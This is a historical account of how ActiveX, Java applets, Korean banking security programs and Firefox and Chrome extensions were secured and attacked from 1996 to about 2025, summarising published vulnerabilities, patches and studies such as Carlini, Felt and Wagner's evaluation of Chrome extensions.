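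The club had not signed its control. *ActiveX used as hacking tool* (Wingfield, 1997) quotes Cornelius Willis, a Microsoft product manager, as saying, "You cannot take candy from strangers." Willis hoped people would learn not to run anonymous code. Brad Silverberg, a senior vice president at Microsoft, said in an open letter to internet users, reprinted in the RISKS Digest, that Internet Explorer would not have downloaded the control at its default setting and that the club could just as easily have attacked any other browser.

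Silverberg was right about the default. The theft worked only if the victim had lowered the setting and, at "medium", had also clicked "yes". His second point was only partly fair, because users had to install a Netscape plug-in by hand, whereas a control installed itself once they agreed. A signature would not have changed the theft itself, because a signed control from a plausible small company could have queued the same payment if the victim had accepted it.

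The default was also easy to undo. In March 1997 Tea Vui Huang, a programmer in Singapore, showed that a downloaded Windows 95 utility could change the browser's security setting to "none" without notifying the user. Microsoft told Bingley that this was not a security issue, because the user saw a warning before running the file. Two years later, the Melissa virus did much the same to Word's settings.

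### Finding the culprit afterwards

Accountability deters attackers only if victims can work out which program did the damage. Felten asked readers of the RISKS Digest to imagine accepting a control signed by X. Moments later, the computer exchanges unexplained data with the network, and then the disk is erased, along with the evidence. X may be guilty, but so may Y, whose control arrived three days earlier and could have been waiting. Even if the attacker leaves the disk intact, the evidence on it can't be trusted, because a program with full access to the machine could have planted it.

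The obvious answer is to keep a log. O'Reilly notes that Internet Explorer did not keep detailed records of the controls it ran, though a later version might. But a control with all the user's rights on Windows 95 could rewrite any log the browser kept. Hopwood argued in the RISKS Digest that a trustworthy log was feasible only for systems that run code in a restricted environment. Microsoft had offered accountability for the programs that would not fit in a sandbox, and if Hopwood was right, accountability needed at least a small sandbox around the log. (Jerry Leichter, another contributor, allowed that Windows NT could have protected one.)

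Sometimes there may be no culprit. In the same issue, Brent Laminack imagined two controls from honest publishers. One offers a menu of the commands on the computer and saves their names in a file called mycommands. The other does housekeeping at set times by running every command in a file that happens to have the same name. It starts Word, then Excel, and then runs "format c:", which erases the disk. Both controls are signed and have done exactly what their publishers advertised.

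Signatures did not prevent hijacking either, and could make it worse. If a reputable company signs a control with a bug that lets a web page run commands through it, an attacker can keep a copy and offer it from another page, where visitors see the company's certificate and accept. Any investigation then leads to the company. Hopwood pointed out that the company could not effectively withdraw the faulty version, because releasing a corrected one did not protect people who had never installed it. He wrote that he had already found a control that could be exploited to run arbitrary commands. Experts at CERT/CC's workshop in 2000 considered such misuse of legitimate controls a significantly greater concern than controls like Exploder.

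### The Java sandbox

Sun released Java in 1995, and Netscape soon built it into Navigator. A Java applet consists of bytecode, which is a set of instructions for an imaginary computer. A program called the Java virtual machine carries out these instructions, so it can refuse an applet's request before it reaches the real computer. ActiveX had no such layer between native controls and the computer.

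*Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) describes Java's original security rules. An applet from the network could not read or write any file, and could connect only to the computer it came from. Java code already on the user's disk was fully trusted. The virtual machine told the two apart by using the call stack, the list of running routines in which each has called the next. Before opening a file, for example, Java's library searched the stack and refused if it found any code from the network.

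These rules kept applets from stealing files, but they also meant that a drawing program could not save a drawing. Wallach and colleagues observe that nobody could write a replacement for a word processor under these rules, and many developers complained.

The sandbox also had flaws. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reported a series of them, including one in the network rule. An Internet name such as example.com stands for one or more numerical addresses. When an applet asked to connect to a name, Java looked up the name's addresses and allowed the connection if any of them belonged to the applet's home server. An attacker who ran the name server for a domain could therefore list two addresses for one name, his own server's and that of a machine inside the victim's company. The first address satisfied the check, and the applet connected to the second. The researchers built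 such an applet and used an old security hole in a mail program to run commands on the machine it reached.

Hopwood found a worse flaw. Java stored code in folders named after the code's package, a group of related components. If a package name began with a slash, Java looked for the code at that exact place on the user's disk and trusted it as local. Netscape saved what it downloaded in a cache on the disk. An applet could therefore have the browser fetch hostile code as ordinary data, then guess the cached file's name and load it. The hostile code, now trusted, could call native code with all the user's rights. Netscape fixed the flaw in Navigator 2.02, according to Securing Java.

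Microsoft cited published reports of such flaws as evidence that a sandbox alone was inadequate. When another hole turned up in March 1997, Denny (1997) remarked on a mailing list that it left Java with no more control than ActiveX, which had none. But Sun and Netscape repaired the Java flaws, whereas an ActiveX control had all the user's rights by design. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, thought the press had paid too much attention to bugs and too little to this difference in design.

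### Signed applets and stack inspection

Sun's first method for letting applets out of the sandbox was no more selective than Microsoft's. Version 1.1 of its Java Development Kit, released in February 1997, supported signed applets, and its applet viewer gave any applet signed by a trusted party the same full rights as a local program.

Netscape and Microsoft did better in version 4 of their browsers. The browser used a signature to identify who had signed a piece of code, then looked up which rights that signer's code could have, such as reading files. To use a right, the code first had to call a routine named `enablePrivilege`. If the browser's policy allowed it, the virtual machine recorded the privilege beside the calling routine's entry on the call stack. The record disappeared when the calling routine finished, so a programmer could not accidentally leave a privilege on. Wallach and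 colleagues call this technique extended stack introspection, but it became better known as stack inspection.

When anything tried to open a file, the library searched the stack from the newest entry to the oldest. It allowed the request if it came to a note for that privilege, and refused if it first came to code that the policy barred from files. The table shows the result for an applet without file rights and a trusted library that has switched its own on:

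| Order of calls | What settles the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applet calls the file routine | The applet | Refused |
| Applet calls the library, which calls the file routine | The library's note | Allowed |
| Library calls the applet, which calls the file routine | The applet | Refused |

The last row shows a luring attack, in which hostile code gets a trusted program to call it and tries to use that program's privileges. The search stops at the applet, before reaching the library's note.

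If the search reached the end of the stack without finding either, Netscape refused the request and Microsoft allowed it. Wallach and colleagues regard Netscape's choice as the one that follows least privilege, and Microsoft's as easier for developers, because their existing programs would keep working.

Stack inspection did not eliminate the confused deputy problem. In the middle row, the applet still chooses which file the library opens, so the library has to check the name. The paper gives a sample library that confines applets to one folder by putting the folder's name in front of whatever name the applet supplies. A comment in the code warns that a safe version would also have to handle "..", which refers to the parent folder. Otherwise, an applet could use the library's rights to read files outside the folder, much as Hardy's user reached the billing records by naming a file.

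The paper considered Hardy's own remedy, the capability, as one alternative. Capabilities suited Java well because a program could not forge a reference to an object. But they would have required new versions of Java's libraries and broken existing applets, and nothing stopped a program from passing its capabilities on to another. The paper also explained that browsers did not rely on the processor's memory protection because it would have been too slow. Java programs crossed between more and less trusted code about 30,000 times per second of computing. Each crossing took about 0.2 microseconds in software but would have taken 230 with hardware protection, which the paper estimated would have made programs seven to nine times slower.

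Home users still had to decide which signers got which rights. Wallach and colleagues expected people to click "OK" without reading if the dialogs came too often. They suggested bundling rights into sets with names such as "typical game privileges", or leaving the choice to an administrator. Microsoft requested permission when the applet loaded, before the user had seen what it did. Netscape waited until the applet first tried to use a right, by which time the user might have an hour's unsaved work in it. In 1996, Dean and colleagues had proposed avoiding some of these permission requests by having the browser itself display the Save dialog and give the applet only the file that the user picked.

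In Internet Explorer 4, these finer permissions applied only to Java code. A native ActiveX control still got either full access or none. O'Reilly notes that if a page contained both kinds of code, the control made the limits on the Java code irrelevant.

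## How Microsoft restricted ActiveX, 1999 to 2026

Authenticode checked signatures only at installation, so it could not protect users from the misuse of legitimate controls already on their computers. Windows and other programs installed controls of their own, and any web page could tell Internet Explorer to load one and give it commands. If the control could write files, a hostile page might use it as a confused deputy, getting it to write files wherever the page's author chose.

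### Safe for scripting

Microsoft let each control's author decide whether web pages could safely use the control. A page could give a control starting values or script it by calling its functions and changing its properties, and the author could mark the control as safe for either. According to Johns, an author who marked a control "safe for scripting" was asserting that it would not damage the system or compromise the user's security, whatever commands a page gave it and in whatever order. Internet Explorer then let every page script the control without asking the user.

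This promise was hard to keep because it had to hold for every page anyone might write, and in 1996 a control's author had no way to limit it to particular pages. Johns wrote that marking his own small example control "sure did scare me". He first checked, among other things, that it never touched the file system and that it corrected any bad input, but nobody else had to check. The mark could be two registry entries, so a setup program could add it even to a control somebody else had written.

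Microsoft wrongly made the promise for two of its own controls. In bulletin MS99-032, published on 31 August 1999, Microsoft (1999) admitted that a web page could use them to do anything the user could do on the computer. One, scriptlet.typelib, was a developer tool that could create and change files. The other, Eyedog, was part of Windows' diagnostic software and could read details of the computer from the registry. Eyedog also had a buffer overrun, a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory by sending it more data than it has room for.

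The patch removed the "safe" mark from scriptlet.typelib, so Internet Explorer asked the user before loading it, but a user who agreed was as exposed as before. For Eyedog, the patch set a "kill bit", which stopped Internet Explorer from loading the control at all.

### BubbleBoy

Outlook and Outlook Express displayed formatted email with Internet Explorer, so a message could use an ActiveX control just as a web page could. In November 1999, someone emailed Network Associates, an antivirus company, a worm called BubbleBoy. It was a script inside the message itself, and it used the scriptlet.typelib control to write to the disk. In Outlook it ran when the user opened the message, but in Outlook Express it ran when the message was shown in the preview pane (Bekker, 1999, *"BubbleBoy" Virus Reported*). The user didn't have to open an attachment or answer a prompt.

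According to CBS News' *'Bubbleboy' Virus Infects PCs*, the worm sent itself to every address in the mail program and changed the computer's registered owner to "Bubbleboy". A Microsoft spokesman said people who had installed the August update were already protected.

BubbleBoy hardly spread. CERT/CC had received no direct reports of infections by June 2000, according to its *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000). But reports of a second worm, kak, which exploited the same control, began in late February 2000, almost six months after the patch, and were still arriving in June. The patch worked, but many people had evidently not installed it.

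Another incorrectly marked control put the macro protections in Office 2000 at risk. It ran the help system's "Show Me" feature, which could operate Office's dialog boxes. According to CERT/CC, a web page could use the control to open the macro security settings and choose the least secure option. Microsoft had signed the control correctly, but the signature made no difference to the attack.

### Security zones and kill bits

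Internet Explorer sorted websites into security zones, each with its own settings. As eWeek's *How to Disable ActiveX Controls in Internet Explorer* explains, every site began in the Internet zone unless somebody listed it in another, such as Trusted Sites. Setting a zone to High turned off ActiveX, scripting and Java for all the sites in it. (Windows later used a label called the Mark of the Web to record that a downloaded file came from the internet.)

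Zones worked well for email. According to Microsoft, the Outlook update that followed ILOVEYOU in 2000 opened all formatted messages in the Restricted zone and disabled scripting and ActiveX there. This would have stopped BubbleBoy and kak even on a computer without the August patch. Few people needed an email to run a program, so the restriction caused little inconvenience. Zones worked less well on the web, because people wanted some sites to use controls, and an unfamiliar hostile site was in the same zone as most of the sites they visited.

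The kill bit is a registry setting that blocks an individual control. It identifies the control by its number and prevents Internet Explorer from loading it, even if it is installed. This addressed Hopwood's objection that a company could not withdraw a faulty signed control, by stopping old copies from running in the browser. Microsoft (2012) therefore advised people to install kill bits even for controls that had never been on their computers.

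Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) describes some of the kill bit's gaps. Programs that did not check for the kill bit could still load a blocked control. The flaw could also be in a separate library file that the control used. Even if the vendor issued a repaired library and a new control with a new number, an attacker could put the old library back on the computer, and the new control might use it. Microsoft advised developers to have the new control check the library's version.

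A kill bit also gave no protection until somebody had found the flaw and Microsoft had distributed the setting. Between April and August 2008, Microsoft issued kill bits for four products from other companies, including Yahoo's music player and a support tool from HP. The Register (2008) reported that in every case the developer's own patch had been available for months. Microsoft was still setting kill bits at other companies' request in March 2012, when one update blocked twelve control numbers from three products.

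Developers could reduce the risk with SiteLock, a Microsoft template that restricted a control to named websites. This was the limit Johns had found missing in 1996. Microsoft recommended SiteLock only as an additional layer of protection, because an attacker who inserted a script into a page on a permitted site could still use the control. Most developers did not use SiteLock, according to Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer*. Internet Explorer 8 therefore added a per-site setting that let users approve a control for one website without approving it for all.

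### The Information Bar, opt-in and Protected Mode

Windows XP Service Pack 2 changed how Internet Explorer asked users about new controls (Andersen and Abella, *Part 5*, August 2004). Previously, a page that tried to install a control opened a dialog box that the user had to answer before doing anything else. The browser now held back this dialog and displayed a notice in the Information Bar, a strip at the top of the page. Microsoft's *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2* mentions an exception for some upgrades to controls the user already had.

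The change mattered because a user who ignored the bar had in effect refused the control, whereas the quickest way back to the page from the old dialog was often to click "yes". But the bar appeared only for controls that were not yet on the computer. A page could still operate an installed control without any notice if the control's author had marked it safe.

For a time, the file-compression program WinZip installed a control that its developer had wrongly marked as safe for scripting and had never intended for the browser. According to Microsoft's article on controlling ActiveX, an attacker could exploit an Internet Explorer 6 user who had this control as soon as the user visited a hostile site, without the user clicking anything.

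Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, introduced ActiveX Opt-in to stop such attacks. eWeek's *A Slow Death for ActiveX?* reported that the feature disabled most controls by default, including those already installed. If a page called for a disabled control, the Information Bar appeared and the user had to approve the control. About sixty controls, including Adobe Flash, which played animations and video, were exempt because their makers had designed them for use by web pages.

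After ten years, Microsoft no longer relied only on a control's author to say whether it was safe. A control mistakenly marked "safe" no longer exposed every user who had it. But opt-in did not protect users if an exempt control had a flaw, or if they approved a vulnerable control to see a page.

Windows Vista added Protected Mode, which limited the damage a successful attack could do. According to Microsoft's *IE7 Security in Brief*, Internet Explorer in this mode could display web pages but could not install software or change the user's settings without explicit consent. These limits also applied to ActiveX controls, since they ran inside the browser. Protected Mode was the closest of these measures to a sandbox because it reduced the authority of a running control, whereas all the earlier measures governed whether a control could run. However, it mainly prevented changes to the computer,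 so it gave less protection against an attacker who only wanted to copy files.

### Removing ActiveX from the browser and Office

Microsoft knew that a browser without ActiveX would be safer. Its article *Internet Explorer's ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use* pointed out that users could already turn controls off in a few seconds. "Security is usually easy", the article said; "it's the tradeoffs that are hard." In this case, many websites depended on the controls and would work badly or not at all without them.

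The next restriction therefore applied only to old versions. Many controls did not update themselves, so attackers could exploit flaws that their developers had already fixed. In August 2014 Microsoft added a feature that blocked common outdated controls and offered the user an update, while the rest of the page continued to work. Microsoft said it delayed blocking until 9 September to give organisations time to find out which old controls they relied on. The feature did not apply to sites in the Local Intranet and Trusted Sites zones, where a company might depend on an old control for an internal system.

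In May 2015 Microsoft announced that its new browser, Edge, would not support ActiveX. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) explained that newer web standards had greatly reduced the need for controls. Edge would display PDF files and play Flash itself, and Microsoft was preparing a new kind of extension written in HTML and JavaScript. Web pages could by then do much of what had required a control in 1996, so users lost less from the removal of ActiveX than they would have in 1996.

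Microsoft kept Internet Explorer in Windows 10 for organisations that still needed it. Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer 11 on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022, but its *Support for Internet Explorer ended on June 15, 2022* explains that Edge can still open old sites in "Internet Explorer mode". That mode still supports ActiveX.

Microsoft restricted controls in Office documents much later. Until 2024, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio by default prompted the user before enabling them. The new default disabled all controls, starting with Office 2024 in October 2024 and Microsoft 365, the subscription version, in April 2025, according to Microsoft (2024). Under this default, users could no longer create controls or interact with existing ones.

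A user can still turn ActiveX controls back on, but the change applies to every file in all four programs. Someone who needs one old order form would also re-enable prompts for controls in documents from strangers. Microsoft's support page warns that attackers try to persuade people to do this, for example by telling them they must enable ActiveX to cancel an order.

### Why South Korea required ActiveX

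ActiveX was hardest to give up in South Korea, where people needed it to bank online. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) traces this to the 1990s, when the United States restricted the encryption in exported browsers to keys of 40 and later 56 bits. A Korean government agency responded by developing SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys. The country's Digital Signature Act then set up a system of officially regulated certificates that customers could use to sign transactions.

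Standard browsers supported neither SEED nor the signing system, so banks had to supply both themselves. They chose ActiveX because most customers used Internet Explorer. An ActiveX control could also read the customer's certificate from the hard disk, which an ordinary web page could not. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports that the certificates became compulsory for online banking and shopping in 2002.

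In 2005 a thief used a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, to steal a certificate's password and take money from a bank. The government responded by requiring more security software. By the time of Kim and colleagues' study, customers had to install four add-ons: one for encryption and signing, an antivirus program, a firewall, and a program that encrypted keystrokes on their way to the browser.

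Microsoft designed its prompts on the assumption that users could refuse, but Korean customers who refused could not bank online. Kim and colleagues surveyed volunteers in January 2010, including 379 who had used a Korean online bank. Only 32 percent said they knew exactly why the bank's controls were on their computer, and 19 percent had no idea. The survey did not test whether these people also accepted controls from unfamiliar sites. Still, they had learned from years of banking that respectable websites ask people to install software, and that they had to agree to finish what they were doing.

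The software offered little protection in return. In one case that Kim and colleagues describe, two hackers stole about $386,000 from 86 accounts by recording customers' passwords. Those passwords also unlocked the private keys that customers used to sign transactions, so the signatures did not stop the theft. Of the 80 survey respondents who had also used a foreign bank's website, 24 preferred the Korean service, and 14 of those said the main reason was that it felt more secure.

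### The programs that replaced it

In 2015 the government ended the legal requirement to use the certificates and security programs, partly because foreigners could not obtain certificates. Microsoft was abandoning ActiveX at the same time. But almost all financial companies still required the software as their own policy, and its makers found another way for a web page to reach the customer's files and devices.

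They turned the controls into ordinary Windows programs that act as small web servers on the customer's computer. When the customer opens the bank's page, a script on the page tries to connect to the program. If it gets no reply, the page sends the customer to a download page. Once installed, the program starts with Windows and waits for requests even when the customer is not banking.

This design avoided all of Microsoft's restrictions on ActiveX. Kill bits and opt-in work only on controls that the browser loads, and the browser does not load these programs. Each program has to do its own checks on which websites may send it commands, and Yun and colleagues found that many lacked even basic ones.

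Customers also had to get the programs from their banks. In *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023), security researcher Wladimir Palant describes one program that had changed from a browser extension to a local server, while some banks still distributed and expected the old version. Customers who had installed the program could not tell why their bank told them it was missing. Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, had also broken into some of the download servers and used them to distribute malware.

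### What the 2025 study found

Yun and colleagues examined seven of the required programs and found 19 vulnerabilities, some of which came from the programs' design. The programs meant to stop keyloggers, for example, intercepted keystrokes at the keyboard driver, encrypted them and sent them to the web page, which decrypted them. A hostile page could start the same process with a key it knew and read what the user typed, including in other programs. The makers acknowledged the problem but said they could not remove the function because existing services relied on it.

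In another program, the researchers combined three functions to run their own code on a visitor's computer:

1. A hostile page had the program encrypt a small piece of malware and return the result.
2. The page then gave the program the encrypted file as a logo to download. The program checked the signatures of logos, but files of 256 bytes or less could escape the check and remain in a fixed place on the disk.
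3. Finally, the page had the program decrypt the file and write it to a folder of the attacker's choice, such as one in the Start Menu.

The last step closely resembles the attack on Hardy's compiler.

The programs also weakened encrypted connections to other websites. Each maker added its own certificate authority to those the computer trusted, so that the bank's page could connect securely to the local server. One maker hid its authority's private key in its software. The researchers extracted the key and used it to sign a certificate for google.com that would let an attacker impersonate Google to anyone who had installed the program. Uninstalling five of the seven programs left their certificate authorities on the computer.

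These flaws mattered because many people had the software. In a survey of 400 people, chosen to match the age and sex of Korean internet users, 97 percent of those who banked online had installed it. Fifty-nine percent of all respondents said they did not understand what it did, and only 15 percent knew that it ran all the time. The researchers also examined the computers of 48 volunteers, most of them in their twenties, and found an average of nine such programs on each. Twenty-seven of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier.

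Updating the software was difficult because each bank distributed its own copy. One insurance company still offered a version of one program from February 2019, while a public service offered one from August 2023. Thorough fixes often required changing the websites too, and banks were reluctant to alter working systems. In several cases the software's makers therefore limited which websites could use a dangerous function instead of removing it.

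One maker at first blocked the address from which the researchers had run their demonstration, but not the addresses an attacker would use. It corrected the mistake after the researchers reported it. Some Korean government sites still used ActiveX itself, so their visitors had to keep using Internet Explorer.

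## Browser extensions and Chrome's permission model, 2004 to 2012

The Mozilla Foundation released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. It did not support ActiveX, but users could install extensions, which had as much authority as an ActiveX control. An installed extension worked alongside every page the user visited, including hostile ones.

### How a web page could take over a Firefox extension

Most Firefox extensions were written in JavaScript, the language web pages use for their own scripts. Firefox confined a page's scripts to the site they came from, so a script on one site could not read the user's mail on another, but it did not confine extensions. Onarlioglu, Battal and colleagues (2013) explain in *Securing Legacy Firefox Extensions with SENTINEL* that an extension could use any of the browser's internal components to reach files, the network and stored passwords.

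Firefox also had no barrier between one extension and another. Sears (2009), in *The Dangers of Firefox Extensions*, reports a talk by security researchers Roberto Suggi Liverani and Nick Freeman, who warned that one extension could silently modify another. One unsafe extension could therefore compromise all the others a user had installed.

Even an extension without malicious code was dangerous if a web page could hijack it. Mozilla gave developers the example of a news-reading extension that takes an item from a website, formats it and inserts it into its own window. If the item contained a script, Firefox ran the script with the extension's rights, which included access to the user's files.

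The best-known early case was Greasemonkey, an extension that let people customise websites by installing small "user scripts". Willison (2005) explains the attack in *Understanding the Greasemonkey vulnerability*. Greasemonkey gave user scripts a function that could fetch data from any address. One popular script, Book Burro, used it to show other shops' prices on Amazon's pages. Greasemonkey made the function available by attaching it to an object that the page's own scripts could also see. It then ran the user scripts and removed the function, usually before the page's scripts started.

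A hostile page could grab the function earlier, at the moment Greasemonkey attached it, by using `watch`, a JavaScript feature that ran code whenever a chosen object changed. The function also accepted `file://` addresses, which Firefox used to open files on the user's disk, so the page could list the user's folders, read the files and send them to the attacker.

Gruber (2005) reported that Mark Pilgrim, a programmer who had helped promote Greasemonkey, advised people to uninstall it. Naraine (2005) reported that developers gave the same advice for all versions before 0.3.5. Version 0.3.5, an emergency release, was safe because it disabled all of Greasemonkey's special functions, but this also stopped many user scripts from working.

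Firefox defended against such attacks with stack inspection, as Netscape's Java system had, and refused to open a file if a web page's code was on the call stack. Djeric and Goel (2010), in *Securing Script-Based Extensibility in Web Browsers*, describe several ways around this. In one, the extension passed the page's text to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. Firefox then treated the result as the extension's own code and allowed all its requests. Mozilla patched one flaw in `eval`, but an attacker could evade the patch by setting a timer to call the function later, when no page code remained on the stack. Djeric and Goel found that roughly a third of Firefox's critical security advisories concerned page scripts gaining privileges they should not have had.

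Wladimir Palant, who wrote the ad blocker Adblock Plus, spent about ten hours checking 78 of the 100 most popular Firefox extensions. His *Vulnerable extensions survey* (Palant, 2009) reported severe flaws in 14, most of which would let a web page take over the browser. None of the ten most popular extensions was among the 14, but the code of some others was too messy for him to judge.

Mozilla's volunteers reviewed each new version of an extension by hand, with help from a tool that searched the code for suspicious words. *Vetting Browser Extensions For Security Vulnerabilities with VEX* notes that NoScript, a security extension with more than 19,000 lines of code, had 48 releases between January and early October 2011. The paper presents VEX, a tool that traced whether text from a web page could reach a function that would run it. The researchers scanned 2,460 extensions with VEX and found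 seven previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in Wikipedia Toolbar, which took the first script on the current page and passed it to `eval` when the user clicked certain buttons. Its developer had assumed that people would click the buttons only on Wikipedia.

### How much authority extensions needed

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 (88 percent) needed less than the full set of privileges, which Firefox gave to all 25. It also found that 19 (76 percent) used browser functions more powerful than their work required.

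The second figure explains why Mozilla could not just remove the unneeded privileges. An ad blocker, for example, must save its list of advertising servers to disk. Firefox's file component would open any file whose location the extension supplied, so an extension that needed only to save its own list used the same component as one that read the user's letters. Barth and colleagues therefore proposed a new extension system with narrower functions. Their sample was small and included only popular extensions, so the exact percentages may not hold for others, but it was enough to show that extensions seldom needed full authority.

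Google adopted the proposal for its Chrome browser, which gained extensions in 2009. One of the paper's authors, Aaron Boodman, had created Greasemonkey.

### A hostile page in Chrome

Chrome's designers expected honest developers to keep making mistakes, so they tried to limit the damage. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) describes a design in which each extension has a manifest listing the browser functions and websites it requests. An extension that checks for new Gmail messages requests access only to Gmail, so an attacker who hijacks it does not gain access to the user's bank.

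Chrome also splits each extension into two parts. Content scripts run in web pages and can read and change them, but have few other rights. The extension's core holds the permissions listed in the manifest and has no direct contact with web pages. The two parts exchange messages. This technique, called privilege separation, is meant to keep the part most exposed to attack from holding the most authority.

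A third mechanism, which Chrome calls isolated worlds, protects the content scripts. A content script and the page's own scripts have access to the same text, pictures and buttons, but Chrome keeps their functions and variables separate. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that each script can read the others' changes to the page, but they cannot exchange references to JavaScript objects.

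Take a hypothetical extension that saves recipes. Its manifest lists the user's bookmarks and two cooking sites. The content script copies the ingredients from a recipe, and the core displays them in a shopping list. One of the sites lets anybody publish a recipe, and an attacker publishes one with hostile scripts in it. The attacker could try the following:

1. A script on the page tries to grab the extension's functions, as in the Greasemonkey attack. It finds nothing, because the functions are in a separate world.
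2. The attacker hides a script in the ingredients. The content script adds a tick box to each ingredient and puts the list back into the page as HTML, the code that describes a page's content. The hidden script runs, but only in the page's world, where the attacker could run scripts anyway.
3. If the developer has carelessly passed the ingredients to `eval`, the attacker's code runs inside the content script. It can change the recipe page and send messages to the core, but cannot read the bookmarks.
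4. If the core inserts the ingredients into the shopping list as HTML, the hidden script could run there with all the extension's permissions. It can read the bookmarks and use the user's accounts on both cooking sites. It still cannot reach the bank, which is not in the manifest, or the user's documents.

In Firefox, the mistake in step 4 would have exposed every file the user could open.

The manifest protects users only if developers request limited permissions. In *Verified Security for Browser Extensions*, Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson (2010) surveyed extensions in browsers that already tried to limit them and found that many had more privileges than they needed. Chromium Blog's *Writing Extensions More Securely* (2011) urged developers not to copy a manifest blindly from example code or request access to every website when they needed only a couple.

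Google itself weakened the separation that summer. Until then, a content script could get data from another website only through the core. From Chrome 13, it could fetch data directly from any site the extension had permission to use. The Chromium Blog explained that this simplified developers' code, saved memory and allowed Greasemonkey scripts such as Book Burro to work in Chrome. The change also let an attacker who hijacked a content script contact those sites without getting past the core.

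Other browsers followed Chrome's design, some slowly. Apple's Safari adopted the same system. Mozilla offered developers a safer kit that isolated an extension's modules from one another, but Onarlioglu and colleagues found that only 3.4 percent of the top 1,000 Firefox extensions used it. Chrome's extension interface later became the basis for a cross-browser interface, according to *EmPoWeb* (2019). *Browser Extension (In)Security* (Fass, 2026) still describes extensions as having a manifest, a privileged core and restricted content scripts.

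### Testing the design on 100 extensions

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well these protections worked. They examined the 50 most popular extensions in Chrome's official directory in June 2011 and 50 others chosen at random, excluding any with native code. They watched each extension's network traffic, fed it malicious data and read its source code. They then built a working attack for every flaw they counted.

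They considered two kinds of attacker. A web attacker controls a page or something on it, such as an advertisement or a comment. A network attacker is on the same insecure network as the victim, such as a café's Wi-Fi, and can alter anything sent over HTTP, which is unencrypted. HTTPS, the encrypted version, prevents this.

The researchers found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions. Twenty-seven extensions had flaws in the core, which gave an attacker control of the whole extension. Three had flaws in a content script, and 17 added a flaw to websites the user visited. Some extensions had more than one kind of flaw. Twenty-two popular extensions were vulnerable, compared with 18 in the random group. The most widely used vulnerable extension had 768,154 users.

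An earlier study with VEX had found vulnerabilities in only 0.24 percent of Firefox extensions, but it ignored network attackers and relied on an automatic tool to find suspicious code. Carlini and colleagues found the kinds of flaws that study covered in 5 percent of their Chrome sample. The difference does not mean that Chrome's extensions were worse, because nobody had reviewed both browsers' extensions in the same way. For the same reason, the Carlini study cannot show how much safer Chrome's design had made them.

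**Isolated worlds** worked very well. Only two of the 100 extensions had a flaw that let an attacker run code in a content script. This was due to the isolation rather than more careful coding. In six extensions, a content script inserted untrusted text as HTML, as in step 2 of the recipe example. The isolation kept the attacker out of the extension, though the website was still at risk. The same mistake in the core, which had no such protection, caused 20 of the 50 core vulnerabilities.

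Isolation did not stop a page from imitating the user's clicks. The Google Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked for confirmation before placing a call. But it put the confirmation box in the page, so a hostile page could simulate clicks on both the number and the box, and the extension would call from the user's account. The extension acted as a confused deputy, since the attacker ran no code in it.

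Privilege separation was rarely needed because isolated worlds stopped most attacks first. In the two extensions where it was needed, it kept the attacker from taking over the core, but not from making the core fetch data from other websites and pass on the results.

The researchers also asked what would happen if isolation failed in the other 61 extensions that had content scripts. In 38 of them (62 percent), an attacker who controlled the content script would gain none of the core's permissions. The attacker would gain some of them in 19 extensions and all of them in four, including AdBlock. AdBlock's content script could ask the core to run a function by sending its name, and the core did not check that the developer had intended to allow that function. An attacker could therefore send the name `eval`. Chrome required developers to separate the content script from the core, but it could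 not ensure that they limited what the core would do at the content script's request.

The core was also open to attacks that bypassed the content script. Speeddial kept a list of recently closed pages and inserted their titles into one of its own pages as HTML, so a hostile website could attack the core by putting a script in its title. The browser passed the title directly to the core. Carlini and colleagues found five vulnerabilities of this kind.

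Network attacks were a much bigger problem, accounting for 44 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. Many extensions used an unencrypted connection to load a script from Google Analytics, which records how people use a product. An attacker in the café could replace that script with their own, which then ran in the core. Chrome's design focused on hostile websites and had no defense against this.

**Permissions** reduced the severity of about half of the core vulnerabilities. Without them, the researchers reasoned, every attacker who took over a core would have had all the browser's privileges. With them, the worst flaw in each of the 27 extensions had these consequences:

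| What the attacker gained | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Access to all websites | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or access to particular sensitive sites | 8 |
| Access to harmless sites, or the ability to annoy the user | 3 |
| No permissions | 4 |

The 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions slightly less often than the other 73, though the difference could have been due to chance. Carlini and colleagues had expected developers who neglected security to request too many permissions as well.

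For the 12 extensions in the first row, permissions still kept the attacker away from the user's files, which was a real improvement on Firefox. But an attacker with access to every website could reach most of what was worth stealing from somebody who did their banking, email and work in the browser.

### Why optional good practice was not enough

Developers could have avoided many of these flaws easily. Using HTTPS where it was available and inserting untrusted text as plain text instead of HTML required no expertise, but Carlini and colleagues found that 31 of the 100 extensions had at least one vulnerability because their developers had not taken these precautions.

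Google at first relied on persuasion. In July 2011 it recommended both habits on the Chromium Blog and announced that Chrome 14 would let developers attach a Content Security Policy to an extension. Such a policy lists the sources from which a page may run scripts, and the browser ignores scripts from anywhere else, including, by default, those written directly into the page's HTML. If an attacker inserts a script into a shopping list, the browser may still display the surrounding text but does not run the script. That October, *Secure Chrome extensions* (West, 2011) urged developers to adopt a policy and mentioned that the Chromium team was still adding one to its own 70 or so samples.

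The researchers' sample dates from just before this campaign, so it cannot show whether the advice worked. Their contact with developers suggests that advice alone would have left many users exposed. They reached the developers of 32 vulnerable extensions and offered help. The developers fixed the flaws in 19 extensions and acknowledged those in another seven, but had not completely fixed the seven by February 2012. Two of those seven were Google's. Several developers had meanwhile introduced new vulnerabilities.

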